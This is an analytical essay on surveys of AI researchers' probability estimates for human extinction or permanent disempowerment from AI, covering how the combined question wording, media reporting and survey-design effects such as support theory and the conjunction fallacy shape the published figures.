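The median estimate for extinction is 2%, but subtracting the disempowerment median of 4% from the combined median of 5% gives 1%. The subtraction fails because the medians come from different people. Gus has the middle estimate for extinction, but his combined estimate is 20%, far above the combined median.

The means do add up, but they depend heavily on Hana's answers. The median for disempowerment is twice the median for extinction, but the mean for extinction is higher than the mean for disempowerment. Without Hana's answers, the mean falls to 2% for extinction and 6% for disempowerment. A survey that asked about the outcomes separately would therefore need to publish more than one kind of average.

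The same thing happens in the real data. On the five-outcome question, the medians from the best outcome to the worst were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These add up to only 75%, although AI Impacts told each respondent to make the five answers add up to 100%. The means were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which do add up to 100%.

### Grace on the share for literal extinction

Katja Grace listed the problem among the survey's significant limitations in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025. With the broader wording, she wrote, "it isn't clear how much probability participants place on literal extinction", as opposed to severe disempowerment or other extremely bad scenarios.

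Grace added that there is some evidence the share for extinction is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks when they explained their answers in writing. Anecdotally, AI researchers also often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

Neither observation gives much idea of the size of the share. A respondent who writes about disempowerment has thought of it, but may still have put most of their percentage on extinction. Respondents' concern about a scenario also doesn't show how likely they think it is. In 2023, 86% of those who rated a list of worrying scenarios thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. They could hold that view and still think AI is more likely to cause human extinction than equally severe disempowerment.

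The scenario ratings do not clearly show greater concern about disempowerment than about extinction. An AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong drew more extreme concern than AI systems that become powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions. These scenarios only roughly match extinction and permanent disempowerment, since a catastrophe might not kill everyone and humans' reduced role might be temporary. Grace has read far more of the respondents' comments than most people, so her impression deserves some weight, but it is still an impression, and "low" could mean a tenth of the total or nearly half.

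Grace also thinks that for many purposes it does not matter which of the two outcomes people mean. But she warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, perhaps more than one would expect, because the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind, and readers who see only "extinction" could worry about the wrong one. For example, people might picture an engineered virus when they hear "extinction", but governments that can no longer function without AI when they hear "disempowerment".

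### How 5% became a chance of extinction

Many news outlets had already used the shorter description in January 2024. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* does not mention disempowerment. It opens with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which also mixes up two versions of the question, since the version about failing to control AI had a median of 10%.

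IT Brew (2024) reported an "average estimate of 5%" for AI "causing human extinction". The 5% was the median, and the question also covered permanent disempowerment. The article made the result sound more severe by leaving out disempowerment. It also made the result sound milder by calling the median an average, since most readers take "average" to mean the mean, which was 16.2% for the general version of the question.

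Some outlets took their figures from the five-outcome question. In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), the majority who gave at least 5% seems to be the 58% who gave at least that probability to extremely bad outcomes. The question mentioned extinction only as an example of such outcomes, though the article's text refers more loosely than its headline to an "extinction-level event". The 5% figure is also an upper limit on the median for extinction, but the headline presents it as a lower limit.

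The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* kept the words "or other extremely bad outcomes" in its text but wrongly reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of such outcomes. In the paper, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance. The 48% figure is the share among optimists, the respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

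Semafor wrote of an "existential threat to humanity" instead of extinction. This is closer to the AI Impacts question, since an existential threat can include permanent disempowerment, but many readers will still take it to mean that everyone dies.

AI Impacts itself sometimes shortened the combined outcome to "human extinction". In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the section with the combined results is headed "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and the caption of its main table calls the answers estimates of "the probability that AI causes human extinction". The abstract uses the more careful phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction". A journalist could have copied "extinction" from the paper without reading the full question.

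The later Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. It then lists several well-known people's estimates, mostly without saying which meaning each person had in mind.

### Objections to the survey

Scientific American did include the words about disempowerment, and it interviewed several researchers who distrusted the results. Their main worry was that the survey exaggerates the risk. None of them asked how much of the 5% was extinction, but some of their objections also affect the answer.

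Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. That objection is fair for the five-outcome question, but the combined questions don't require this assumption. Anyone who thinks such machines are impossible, and expects no catastrophe from weaker ones, can answer 0%.

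On the survey's focus, AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. The combined question came at the end.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He said it encourages speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism." This omission also makes the combined answer harder to interpret. A respondent who imagines an attack with biological weapons will probably think of mass death, while one who imagines companies handing their decisions to AI will probably think of people who survive without power. Even the version of the question about humans failing to control AI could refer to either outcome. Grace told the magazine that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers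 consider existential risk a concern.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that the people who reply to such invitations tend to be junior researchers or people keen to be heard.

She was partly right about seniority. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general. Their opinions were much the same, however, with 59% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people who had spent 20 years or more in their current field, the figure was 48%.

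It is harder to rule out that people with strong opinions were more willing to respond. Few could have known that the survey would ask about extinction, since the invitation did not mention risk and the topic first appeared on the third page. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, many of them probably before that page. Almost everyone who started answering finished. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still be 5% even if the 5% who did not finish and those who skipped the combined question were all the least worried people.

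Activists may well have been more likely to respond, but the 5% median on the combined question does not depend on them. The more convincing evidence for this comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, whose median was also 5%. Those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%.

One comparison between these groups looks like a mistake. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but their next table gives the same group's median for those outcomes as 5%. At least one of these results is wrong, because if 71% of a group answer more than 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%.

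Payment might also reduce the influence of people with strong views, by giving everyone else a reason to take part. When a reader asked about the 2022 survey's response rate, Grace (2023) doubted that the $50 had made much difference. But in the pilot for the next survey, AI Impacts offered money to one small random group and not to another, and the paid group responded substantially more often, so AI Impacts decided to pay everybody.

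Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes a strong interest in AI risk. AI Impacts answers that this kind of work is easy to fund, so it has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the survey money goes to respondents. This addresses the concern that funders pay for alarming results, but it does not rule out that people who already worry about AI risk tend to write questions about it. Grace told Scientific American that opinions within AI Impacts are more varied than outsiders assume, and that she has written about the case against AI driving humanity extinct.

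Another objection is that people who answer 5% may have a much smaller probability in mind. In one experiment, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally answer 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave figures much higher than 5%, and it would be strange if they had all meant tiny probabilities.

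Dietterich doubted that most respondents analyse the risks carefully, and Grace does not claim that they do. She calls the results rough estimates and says they are worth collecting because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The combined question can refute that assumption, because a researcher who expects permanent disempowerment is worried too, but it is much less useful for estimating the chance that everyone dies.

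### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for newer surveys with similar findings. Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The FAQ still described them as "coming soon" that October, and a reader later commented there to remind her.

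The new results probably won't separate the two outcomes. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it asks almost entirely identical questions every year, and it describes only two types of question related to extinction, the five-outcome question and the combined question. It could have added a third in 2024, but Grace doesn't mention one where she explains that the share for extinction is unclear. If the questions are the same, the results will show whether researchers have become more worried since 2023, but not which outcome worries them. AI Impacts could find out by asking another random group about extinction alone and comparing that group's mean with the mean for the combined question.

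## What respondents say they understood

Besides the written answers that Grace drew on, smaller surveys include comments in which people who study AI risk explained what they had counted. The most direct comments are about a question very similar to the one AI Impacts asked.

### Comments from the Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people agreed to let them publish the answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

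This wording is broader than AI Impacts'. It does not mention AI, so an answer can include engineered plagues and nuclear war. It also leaves out "similarly" and "severe", so taken literally it covers any permanent loss of control, even to a humane AI guardian.

The organisers published six comments on the question, and some commenters had clearly not taken it literally. One did not count a future as disempowerment if "reflected human preferences" (roughly, what people would want after thinking it through) still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. That respondent excluded the deliberate creation of a successor species that keeps many human values, even if AI systems then make the decisions.

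This reading may also reduce how much extinction adds to the estimate. If no biological humans remained but their considered wishes still guided the world, the species would be extinct in the ordinary sense. The respondent who wrote about reflected preferences would apparently not have counted that outcome.

Another attendee put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. If that person's combined estimate was near the median of 25%, more than 15 percentage points of it were for disempowerment that they thought might not be bad.

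Another respondent called permanent disempowerment "hard to define" and asked how much control most people have over their own time even today. They thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about. Most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses, so some of it may have little to do with AI.

One respondent thought the two outcomes were closely connected because handing control to AI would probably go badly whatever safety methods people used, which would make extinction quite likely too. In the sixth comment, a respondent described how competition between companies and countries leads to superintelligence that humans cannot control, but did not say what would happen to people afterwards.

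Suppose one person holds the beliefs in this table about the world by 2100, and puts the remaining 70% on humans surviving in control.

| Future | Probability | Counted literally? | Counted only if human values are lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing of value replaces them | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| Humans give way to successors who share their values | 4% | Yes | No |
| Humans live under AI systems that ignore their values | 8% | Yes | Yes |
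| Humans live well under AI systems they cannot dismiss | 12% | Yes | No |
| **Answer to the question** | | **30%** | **14%** |

The same beliefs produce an answer of 30% or 14%, depending on how the respondent reads the question. People who disagree can also give the same answer. Someone who reads the question literally and answers 14% thinks there is an 86% chance that humans will survive and remain in control. The person in the table may also answer 14%, but thinks that chance is only 70%.

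None of the six commenters mentioned a takeover by other humans, but 43 of the 59 attendees wanted the field to spend more on preventing humans from using AI to take over. Such a takeover could lead to a permanent authoritarian state, and attendees' answers could change a lot depending on whether they counted that state as "human disempowerment". The published figures don't show whether they did.

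One critic complained that the organisers had invited attendees partly because they shared a particular cluster of ideas, which the critic guessed covers about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that attendees were selected for their beliefs, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but thought the reading material had influenced them less than the critic implied. The selection probably raised the estimates. It may also have affected how attendees read the question, because people who know Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are more likely than most to consider whether human values survive.

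### Where people draw the line for doom

On the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, one member ran a set of polls because the AI Impacts survey had not separated disempowerment from extinction. Readers had to choose the mildest of eleven scenarios that they would still call doom. In shortened form, the scenarios were:

1. A suffering catastrophe.
2. Human extinction.
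3. AI keeps about a thousand humans alive in a space station forever.
4. AI shelters about a thousand people in a bunker while its own expansion overheats the Earth, and humans eventually repopulate the planet.
5. AI freezes humans during the overheating and revives them when the Earth has recovered.
6. AI causes a catastrophe that kills perhaps 10% of people, and takes control.
7. AI causes a catastrophe of that size but does not take control.
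8. AI takes control without bloodshed and uses a surveillance state to block rival AI and space settlement, but human welfare otherwise rises quickly.
9. AI takes control without bloodshed and blocks rival AI and space settlement with a light touch, and human welfare rises quickly.
10. No group of people becomes worse off, some become very rich, and humans control expansion into space.
11. Every group becomes much better off but far less equal, and humans control expansion into space.

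According to the pollster, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom. This result probably applies only to takeovers in which most people stay alive and live well. The thousand people in the space station also have no control over humanity's future, and a respondent who chose that scenario as the mildest form of doom would count it as doom but not the peaceful takeovers.

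One reader objected that scenarios 3 to 9 could not last, because people who are powerless and in the way "just end up dead". The pollster replied that the question was about which scenarios people consider doom, not how likely each one is. But people who expect disempowerment to end in death cannot easily separate the two questions. The pollster had asked people to count gradual disempowerment followed by AI-caused extinction as extinction.

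Poll respondents also gave probabilities assuming that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. Twelve people estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, with a median of 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, but only five to seven people answered that question. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction, since a catastrophe can kill many people and still leave most of humanity alive.

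One participant gave the catastrophe a 15% probability and disempowerment without mass death 60%. That person's p(doom) is 15%, or 75% if disempowerment counts. The difference is larger than the gap between most optimists and pessimists in the AI Impacts survey.

Samples this small are very weak evidence about anyone else. If the 21 people had been chosen at random from the forum's readers, the true share who leave disempowerment out of "doom" could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%. With six randomly chosen answers, one could be about 97% confident only that the group's median lies between the lowest answer and the highest. But the samples were not random, because people chose whether to take part, and a few probably came from LessWrong after the pollster posted a link there.

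### Earlier questions about lost value

Even if a survey avoids the words "extinction" and "disempowerment", respondents still have to decide which outcomes count. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports on two questions sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI.

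Both questions asked how likely it is that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

Several respondents explained how their number depended on the reading:

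- One person answered 20% to both questions and called the phrase about lost value "confusing". It could mean that the world is destroyed, or that the future is wonderful but could have been far better still. The 20% was an attempt to split the difference. It would have been lower for destruction alone.
- Another person gave 50% to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, but thought 15% was closer on the most plausible narrow reading. The higher figure included futures that fall short simply because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI.
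- A third answered 56% to that question, assuming it was about AI systems doing things that are bad for the future. Taken literally, the question would have got 38%, because the people deploying AI may want bad things themselves, in which case disobedient AI could be an improvement.

These comments are better evidence about wording than a comparison between two people would be, because two people who give different answers may simply disagree about AI. Here each person's beliefs stayed the same and only their reading of the question changed, which cut one estimate by more than two thirds.

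Readers later argued over what "drastically" means. One pointed out in the EA Forum discussion of the results that a future with 99.9% of its possible value might count as a drastic loss in absolute terms, because the missing 0.1% could still be astronomically large. Bensinger had meant a large loss relative to what was possible, and would count the loss of 10% of all reachable galaxies as an existential catastrophe. Others preferred Ord's stricter standard, under which a catastrophe must leave very little of humanity's potential. A future that loses 40% of its possible value is an existential catastrophe by Bensinger's standard but not by Ord's. Bensinger said a new version of the survey would probably give a percentage.

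Bensinger described the outcome instead of calling it "existential risk", out of concern that people sometimes confuse that term with extinction risk. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes a similar survey from August 2020, in which 75 of 135 AI safety and governance researchers took part. It used Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe, and the median probability respondents gave for such a catastrophe due to AI was 10%.

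The 2020 figure is a third of the 30% median on Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what people intended, even though the 2020 question covered more causes, including deliberate misuse. One of the people who ran the 2020 survey suggested that some respondents may have mistaken "existential catastrophe" for "extinction", since people often skip the definitions they are given. The gap may also reflect who responded, since about 19% of Bensinger's respondents who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the earlier survey. Respondents to the earlier survey also had to pick from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

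Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked which scenario would be the cause if an AI-related existential catastrophe happened. One option was that AI systems trained to seek influence cause humans to "become extinct or otherwise permanently lose all influence over the future". Another was that people permanently lose only some influence. The survey therefore separated total from partial loss of influence, but grouped total loss with extinction, two years before AI Impacts asked the combined question.

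In the LessWrong comments on the survey, a reader noticed that even its careful definition of "existential catastrophe due to AI" seemed to include a nuclear war that well-designed AI would have prevented. The organisers had meant to include such cases, but agreed they did not know whether respondents had done so.

### The Harvard audience

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares report how an audience at Harvard answered the AI Impacts question before and after an event in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys.

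The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 stayed in the same range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

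Kestin and Soares summarise the change as a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range. This makes the shift look larger than it was, because the median moved by one range and the mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose by only about six points.

The results are far above the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the two groups answered different questions. In the Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that companies developing AI would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose someone thinks the risk is 60% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and considers the two cases equally likely. That person should answer 60% in the Harvard survey but 35%, the average of the two, in the AI Impacts survey.

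The respondents also differed between the surveys. These respondents had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and their answers afterwards may partly reflect social pressure, though the survey was anonymous. More than two years of AI progress also separated the surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge all these differences, as well as the one in answer format.

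The event may also have changed what people thought the question meant. After hearing for an hour why everyone might die, a listener is likely to think of extinction when asked about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some may have raised their estimate of extinction but not of disempowerment, while others may have come to see disempowerment as more likely or more severe. Every question on the survey was multiple choice, so respondents couldn't explain their answers.

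### What researchers mention unprompted

All of these surveys described a terrible outcome and asked people how likely it was. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into topics.

| Topic | Share of answers |
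|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The last three rows cover at most 8.4% of respondents, or roughly 310 people, since some answers may belong to more than one topic. A few more may have had such outcomes in mind when they wrote about "advanced AI" (2.0%) or unspecified safety fears (1.6%). Most researchers therefore don't think first of extinction or loss of control when asked what worries them.

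Like the AI Impacts ratings of worrying scenarios, this survey does not measure how likely researchers think the outcomes are. Each person could name only one worry, so we can't tell how many would have put extinction second. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not", which goes too far because the results show only that few researchers are *most* concerned about existential risk.

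The categories of existential risk (3.4%) and disempowerment (1.0%) overlap in meaning, so we can't conclude from these figures that extinction worries researchers about three times as much as disempowerment. Existential risk was defined as a fear of "catastrophic or irreversible harm", which can include permanent disempowerment. The example answer was "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", in which a respondent named takeover and extinction together although no survey had suggested the combination. Disempowerment included a loss of "meaning" through automation, which is much milder than anything AI Impacts asked about. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

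O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, though respondents had to define AGI for themselves. Among researchers who considered it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not consider it inevitable.

If most AI researchers seldom think about these outcomes, many of them probably decide what "permanent and severe disempowerment" means in the few seconds before they answer. They may also lack the concepts that the Summit attendees used. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would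 all find power useful. People like these may not distinguish between a loss of control and a loss of values as carefully as somebody who works on existential risk.

### How common each reading is

A single clear comment shows that at least one respondent understood the question in a particular way, but the comments can't be used to estimate how many others did, because people who write comments differ from those who don't. Bensinger noticed that respondents with high estimates were much more likely to leave substantive comments, and did not know why. The six comments from the Summit are also only the ones its organisers considered notable.

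AI Impacts could show a few hundred randomly chosen respondents a short list of futures, such as the space station and the humane guardian, and ask which ones they had included in their answer. Collecting only percentages from a larger sample would not show this. Some respondents would no doubt decide only when they saw the list, but that would also be useful to know.

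## What experiments on question wording show

No published experiment appears to have compared the combined wording with one that names only extinction or only disempowerment. The three versions that AI Impacts used in 2023 all asked about both outcomes together, and differed in the cause of the disaster or the time limit. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other questions, in which researchers gave randomly chosen groups different wordings and compared the answers. These experiments give good reason to think that joining the two outcomes changes people's answers, but their results differ on the size of the change and even its direction.

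### Two questions with one answer

Survey methodologists call a question double-barrelled if it asks about two things but allows only one answer. "Is your doctor friendly and competent?" is an example. A patient whose doctor is rude but competent has no good answer, and anyone who reads a "no" can't tell which quality was missing.

The combined question on AI risk is a little different because it joins its parts with "or" instead of "and". Each person therefore has a correct answer, which is the sum of their two probabilities, but people may not add them. Suppose a researcher would put extinction at 4% and disempowerment with survival at 6%. The consistent answer is 10%, but in a hurry the researcher might think only of extinction and say 4%, think only of the more likely outcome and say 6%, or average the two and say 5%.

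Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, reports two randomised experiments that suggest people sometimes ignore one part of a double-barrelled question. Some respondents got a double-barrelled question, while others got only one of its two parts. The average answers differed between versions, and at least one of the single-part versions was a more valid measure. Respondents took no longer to answer the double question than a single one, and sometimes took less time. Menold concluded that respondents may understand the two parts differently and consider only one. *On the Relationship Between Item Stem Formulation and Criterion Validity* reports a similar experiment with three random groups, in which the number of parts could again affect validity.

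The evidence on how quickly people answer double-barrelled questions is mixed. Bassili and Scott (1996), in *Response Latency as a Signal to Question Problems in Survey Research*, found that people took longer to answer them than nearly identical corrected versions. Slow answers suggest that people notice the problem and try to deal with it, while fast ones suggest that they don't.

Joint statements may also make people less sure of their answers without shifting those answers in either direction. In *Capturing richer information*, Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021) had 40 people answer by drawing an ellipse on a scale, with a wider ellipse for a vaguer or less certain answer. Participants rated statements such as "I like reading books and watching television", and then each half separately. They drew wider ellipses for the joint statements, but the midpoints did not shift significantly.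 A survey that collects one number per person would miss this extra uncertainty. However, the sample was small, and everyone saw the joint statements first, so practice may partly explain why the ellipses were narrower for the separate halves.

The best evidence against always splitting questions comes from *Don't Keep It Too Simple*, which describes an experiment with 2,234 adults in the United States and Britain. Half completed a standard 60-item personality questionnaire, and the other half completed a version that experts had simplified, partly by cutting 29 items down to a single part. The two versions were about equally reliable and equally good at predicting life satisfaction, health and income, but the simplified items were worse at separating the personality traits they were supposed to measure. For instance, "Can be cold and uncaring" had become "Can be cold", which is vaguer. Average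 answers to 25 of the 60 items also shifted noticeably, mostly towards more agreement with the simplified version.

In a personality test, the second half of an item often means nearly the same as the first and makes it clearer. Extinction and disempowerment differ much more in meaning, so this experiment gives little support for the combined question. It does suggest a drawback to splitting the question. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" shows how bad the disempowerment has to be by comparing it to extinction. A separate question about "permanent disempowerment" would lose that comparison, and people might count milder cases.

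### Spelling out the cases

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why people give different probabilities to different descriptions of the same event. In their theory, people judge how much evidence comes to mind for a description, which Tversky and Koehler call its support, and compare that with the support for the alternative:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

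When people read a general description of an event, they have to think of the specific cases themselves, and they miss some. They usually judge the event more probable when the description lists the cases. This is called the unpacking effect.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Those who judged "natural causes" gave an average of 58%. Others judged the same deaths split into three categories, and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to all other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

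In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky refined the theory by separating two effects. If event A happens whenever B or C happens, and B and C exclude each other, then:

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

Naming both extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question can raise people's probability estimates, because it reminds them of outcomes they would have missed. Asking about each separately can raise the combined estimate further. People who see both together may merge them back into one outcome, or start from a figure for one and add too little for the other.

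The first effect could help explain why the AI Impacts mean was lower for "extremely bad" outcomes than for extinction or comparable disempowerment, since spelling out the two outcomes may have brought more to mind. Another possible explanation is the different answer formats. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to give every option an equal share. That share is 20% with five options but 50% when something either happens or doesn't, so the format could have produced the same gap even if everyone had the same disasters in mind.

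Adding disempowerment to a question about extinction is not unpacking, since it makes the event broader. A consistent person should give the same answer or a higher one, so a rise would not in itself show any bias. The bias appears when surveys ask about the two outcomes separately. Suppose "humans survive and stay in control" has 90 units of support in someone's mind, and extinction and disempowerment have 6 each. When one question names both, they get 10 instead of 12, for the reasons Rottenstreich and Tversky gave. The answers are then:

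| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment | 10 / (10 + 90) | 10% |
| Extinction alone | 6 / (6 + 90) | 6.25% |
| Disempowerment alone | 6 / (6 + 90) | 6.25% |

The separate answers total 12.5%, a quarter more than the combined answer, assuming that a person who sees only one of the outcomes doesn't think of the other. Subtraction therefore gives a misleading share for disempowerment. Subtracting the extinction answer from the combined one leaves 3.75% for disempowerment, which makes extinction look more likely, although this person considers the two equally likely. If the survey had asked about disempowerment instead of extinction, the same subtraction would make disempowerment look more likely.

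Steven Sloman, Rottenstreich and co-authors found in 2004 that unpacking a category into typical cases made no difference to people's estimates, while unpacking it into unusual ones lowered them. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", apparently because they concentrated on the examples and forgot the rest. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz reported in 1999 that when people know very little about a subject, their probabilities for two opposite answers can add up to less than 100%. The end of human control is an unfamiliar subject, so the same could happen there. If researchers associate extinction with films about killer robots, a question that mentions extinction first could make them take disempowerment less seriously too. They might then give disempowerment alone a higher probability than "extinction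 or disempowerment".

AI researchers' answers are sensitive to some changes in wording. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation* instead, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. One possible reason is that people who got the second question had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated.

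In another experiment, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research. All of them first saw a definition with four examples, and some also saw a fifth, about reducing bias in AI models. Answers did not differ significantly between the two versions. Adding an example to a list is a smaller change than adding a second outcome to a short question, but the result suggests that AI researchers don't raise or lower their answers every time a question mentions something new.

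### A narrower question with a higher answer

An event can't be less probable than one particular way it could happen, and judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known case in 1983. They told students about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, and about 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The longer description can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but it sounds more like Linda.

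Another of their experiments is closer to the AI Impacts survey. Some students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned that many. The typical answer was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake. The earthquake makes the flood easier to believe in because it gives people a reason why so many might drown.

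AI Impacts similarly asked one group about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, and another about the same outcomes from humans' inability to control AI. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one. The fallacy is one of several possible explanations.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. In the pooled 2022 and 2023 surveys, the control version's mean is about 3.5 points higher, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than two times in a thousand.

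The median doubled because people round their answers. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general version and 51% did on the control version, which was enough to double the median. Rounding can't explain the difference in means, and the higher answers seem to have differed most between the two versions. The middle half of answers spanned 19 points on the general version and 29 on the control version.

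Some people may also have read the control question as conditional. It is about humans' inability to control AI "causing" disaster, which a hurried reader could take to mean "if humans can't control these systems, how likely is disaster?" Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance of disaster if that happens, should answer 10% to the intended question but would answer 50% to the conditional one. Even a few such answers would raise the mean.

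The two versions may also have made people think of different outcomes. Humans who can't control advanced AI are already well on the way to disempowerment, so the cause in the control version is close to one of the outcomes. Readers of the general version might think of engineered viruses and AI-assisted wars, and have mostly extinction in mind. If that is right, some of the extra 3.5 points are for disempowerment that people forgot about when the question did not mention control. This is speculation, but it would mean that the balance between extinction and disempowerment in the combined figure can change from one version to the next, even though both versions describe the outcomes in the same words.

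It is hard to tell whether respondents committed the fallacy or had forgotten some scenarios, because naming a vivid cause makes a story more believable by reminding people of that cause. It would be easier to test whether they read the question as conditional. AI Impacts could first ask how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and then how likely extinction or disempowerment would be if they did. Multiplying the two answers gives the probability that the question about losing control was supposed to measure.

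### After examples of rare events

Changing how the public gave its estimates had a far larger effect. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger describes a survey that accompanied a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Several hundred members of the public first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median was 2%. Karger and his colleagues then went back to the same people, showed them about ten known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The new median was 1 in 30 million.

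That is 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Because people saw the examples and the new answer format together, one can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

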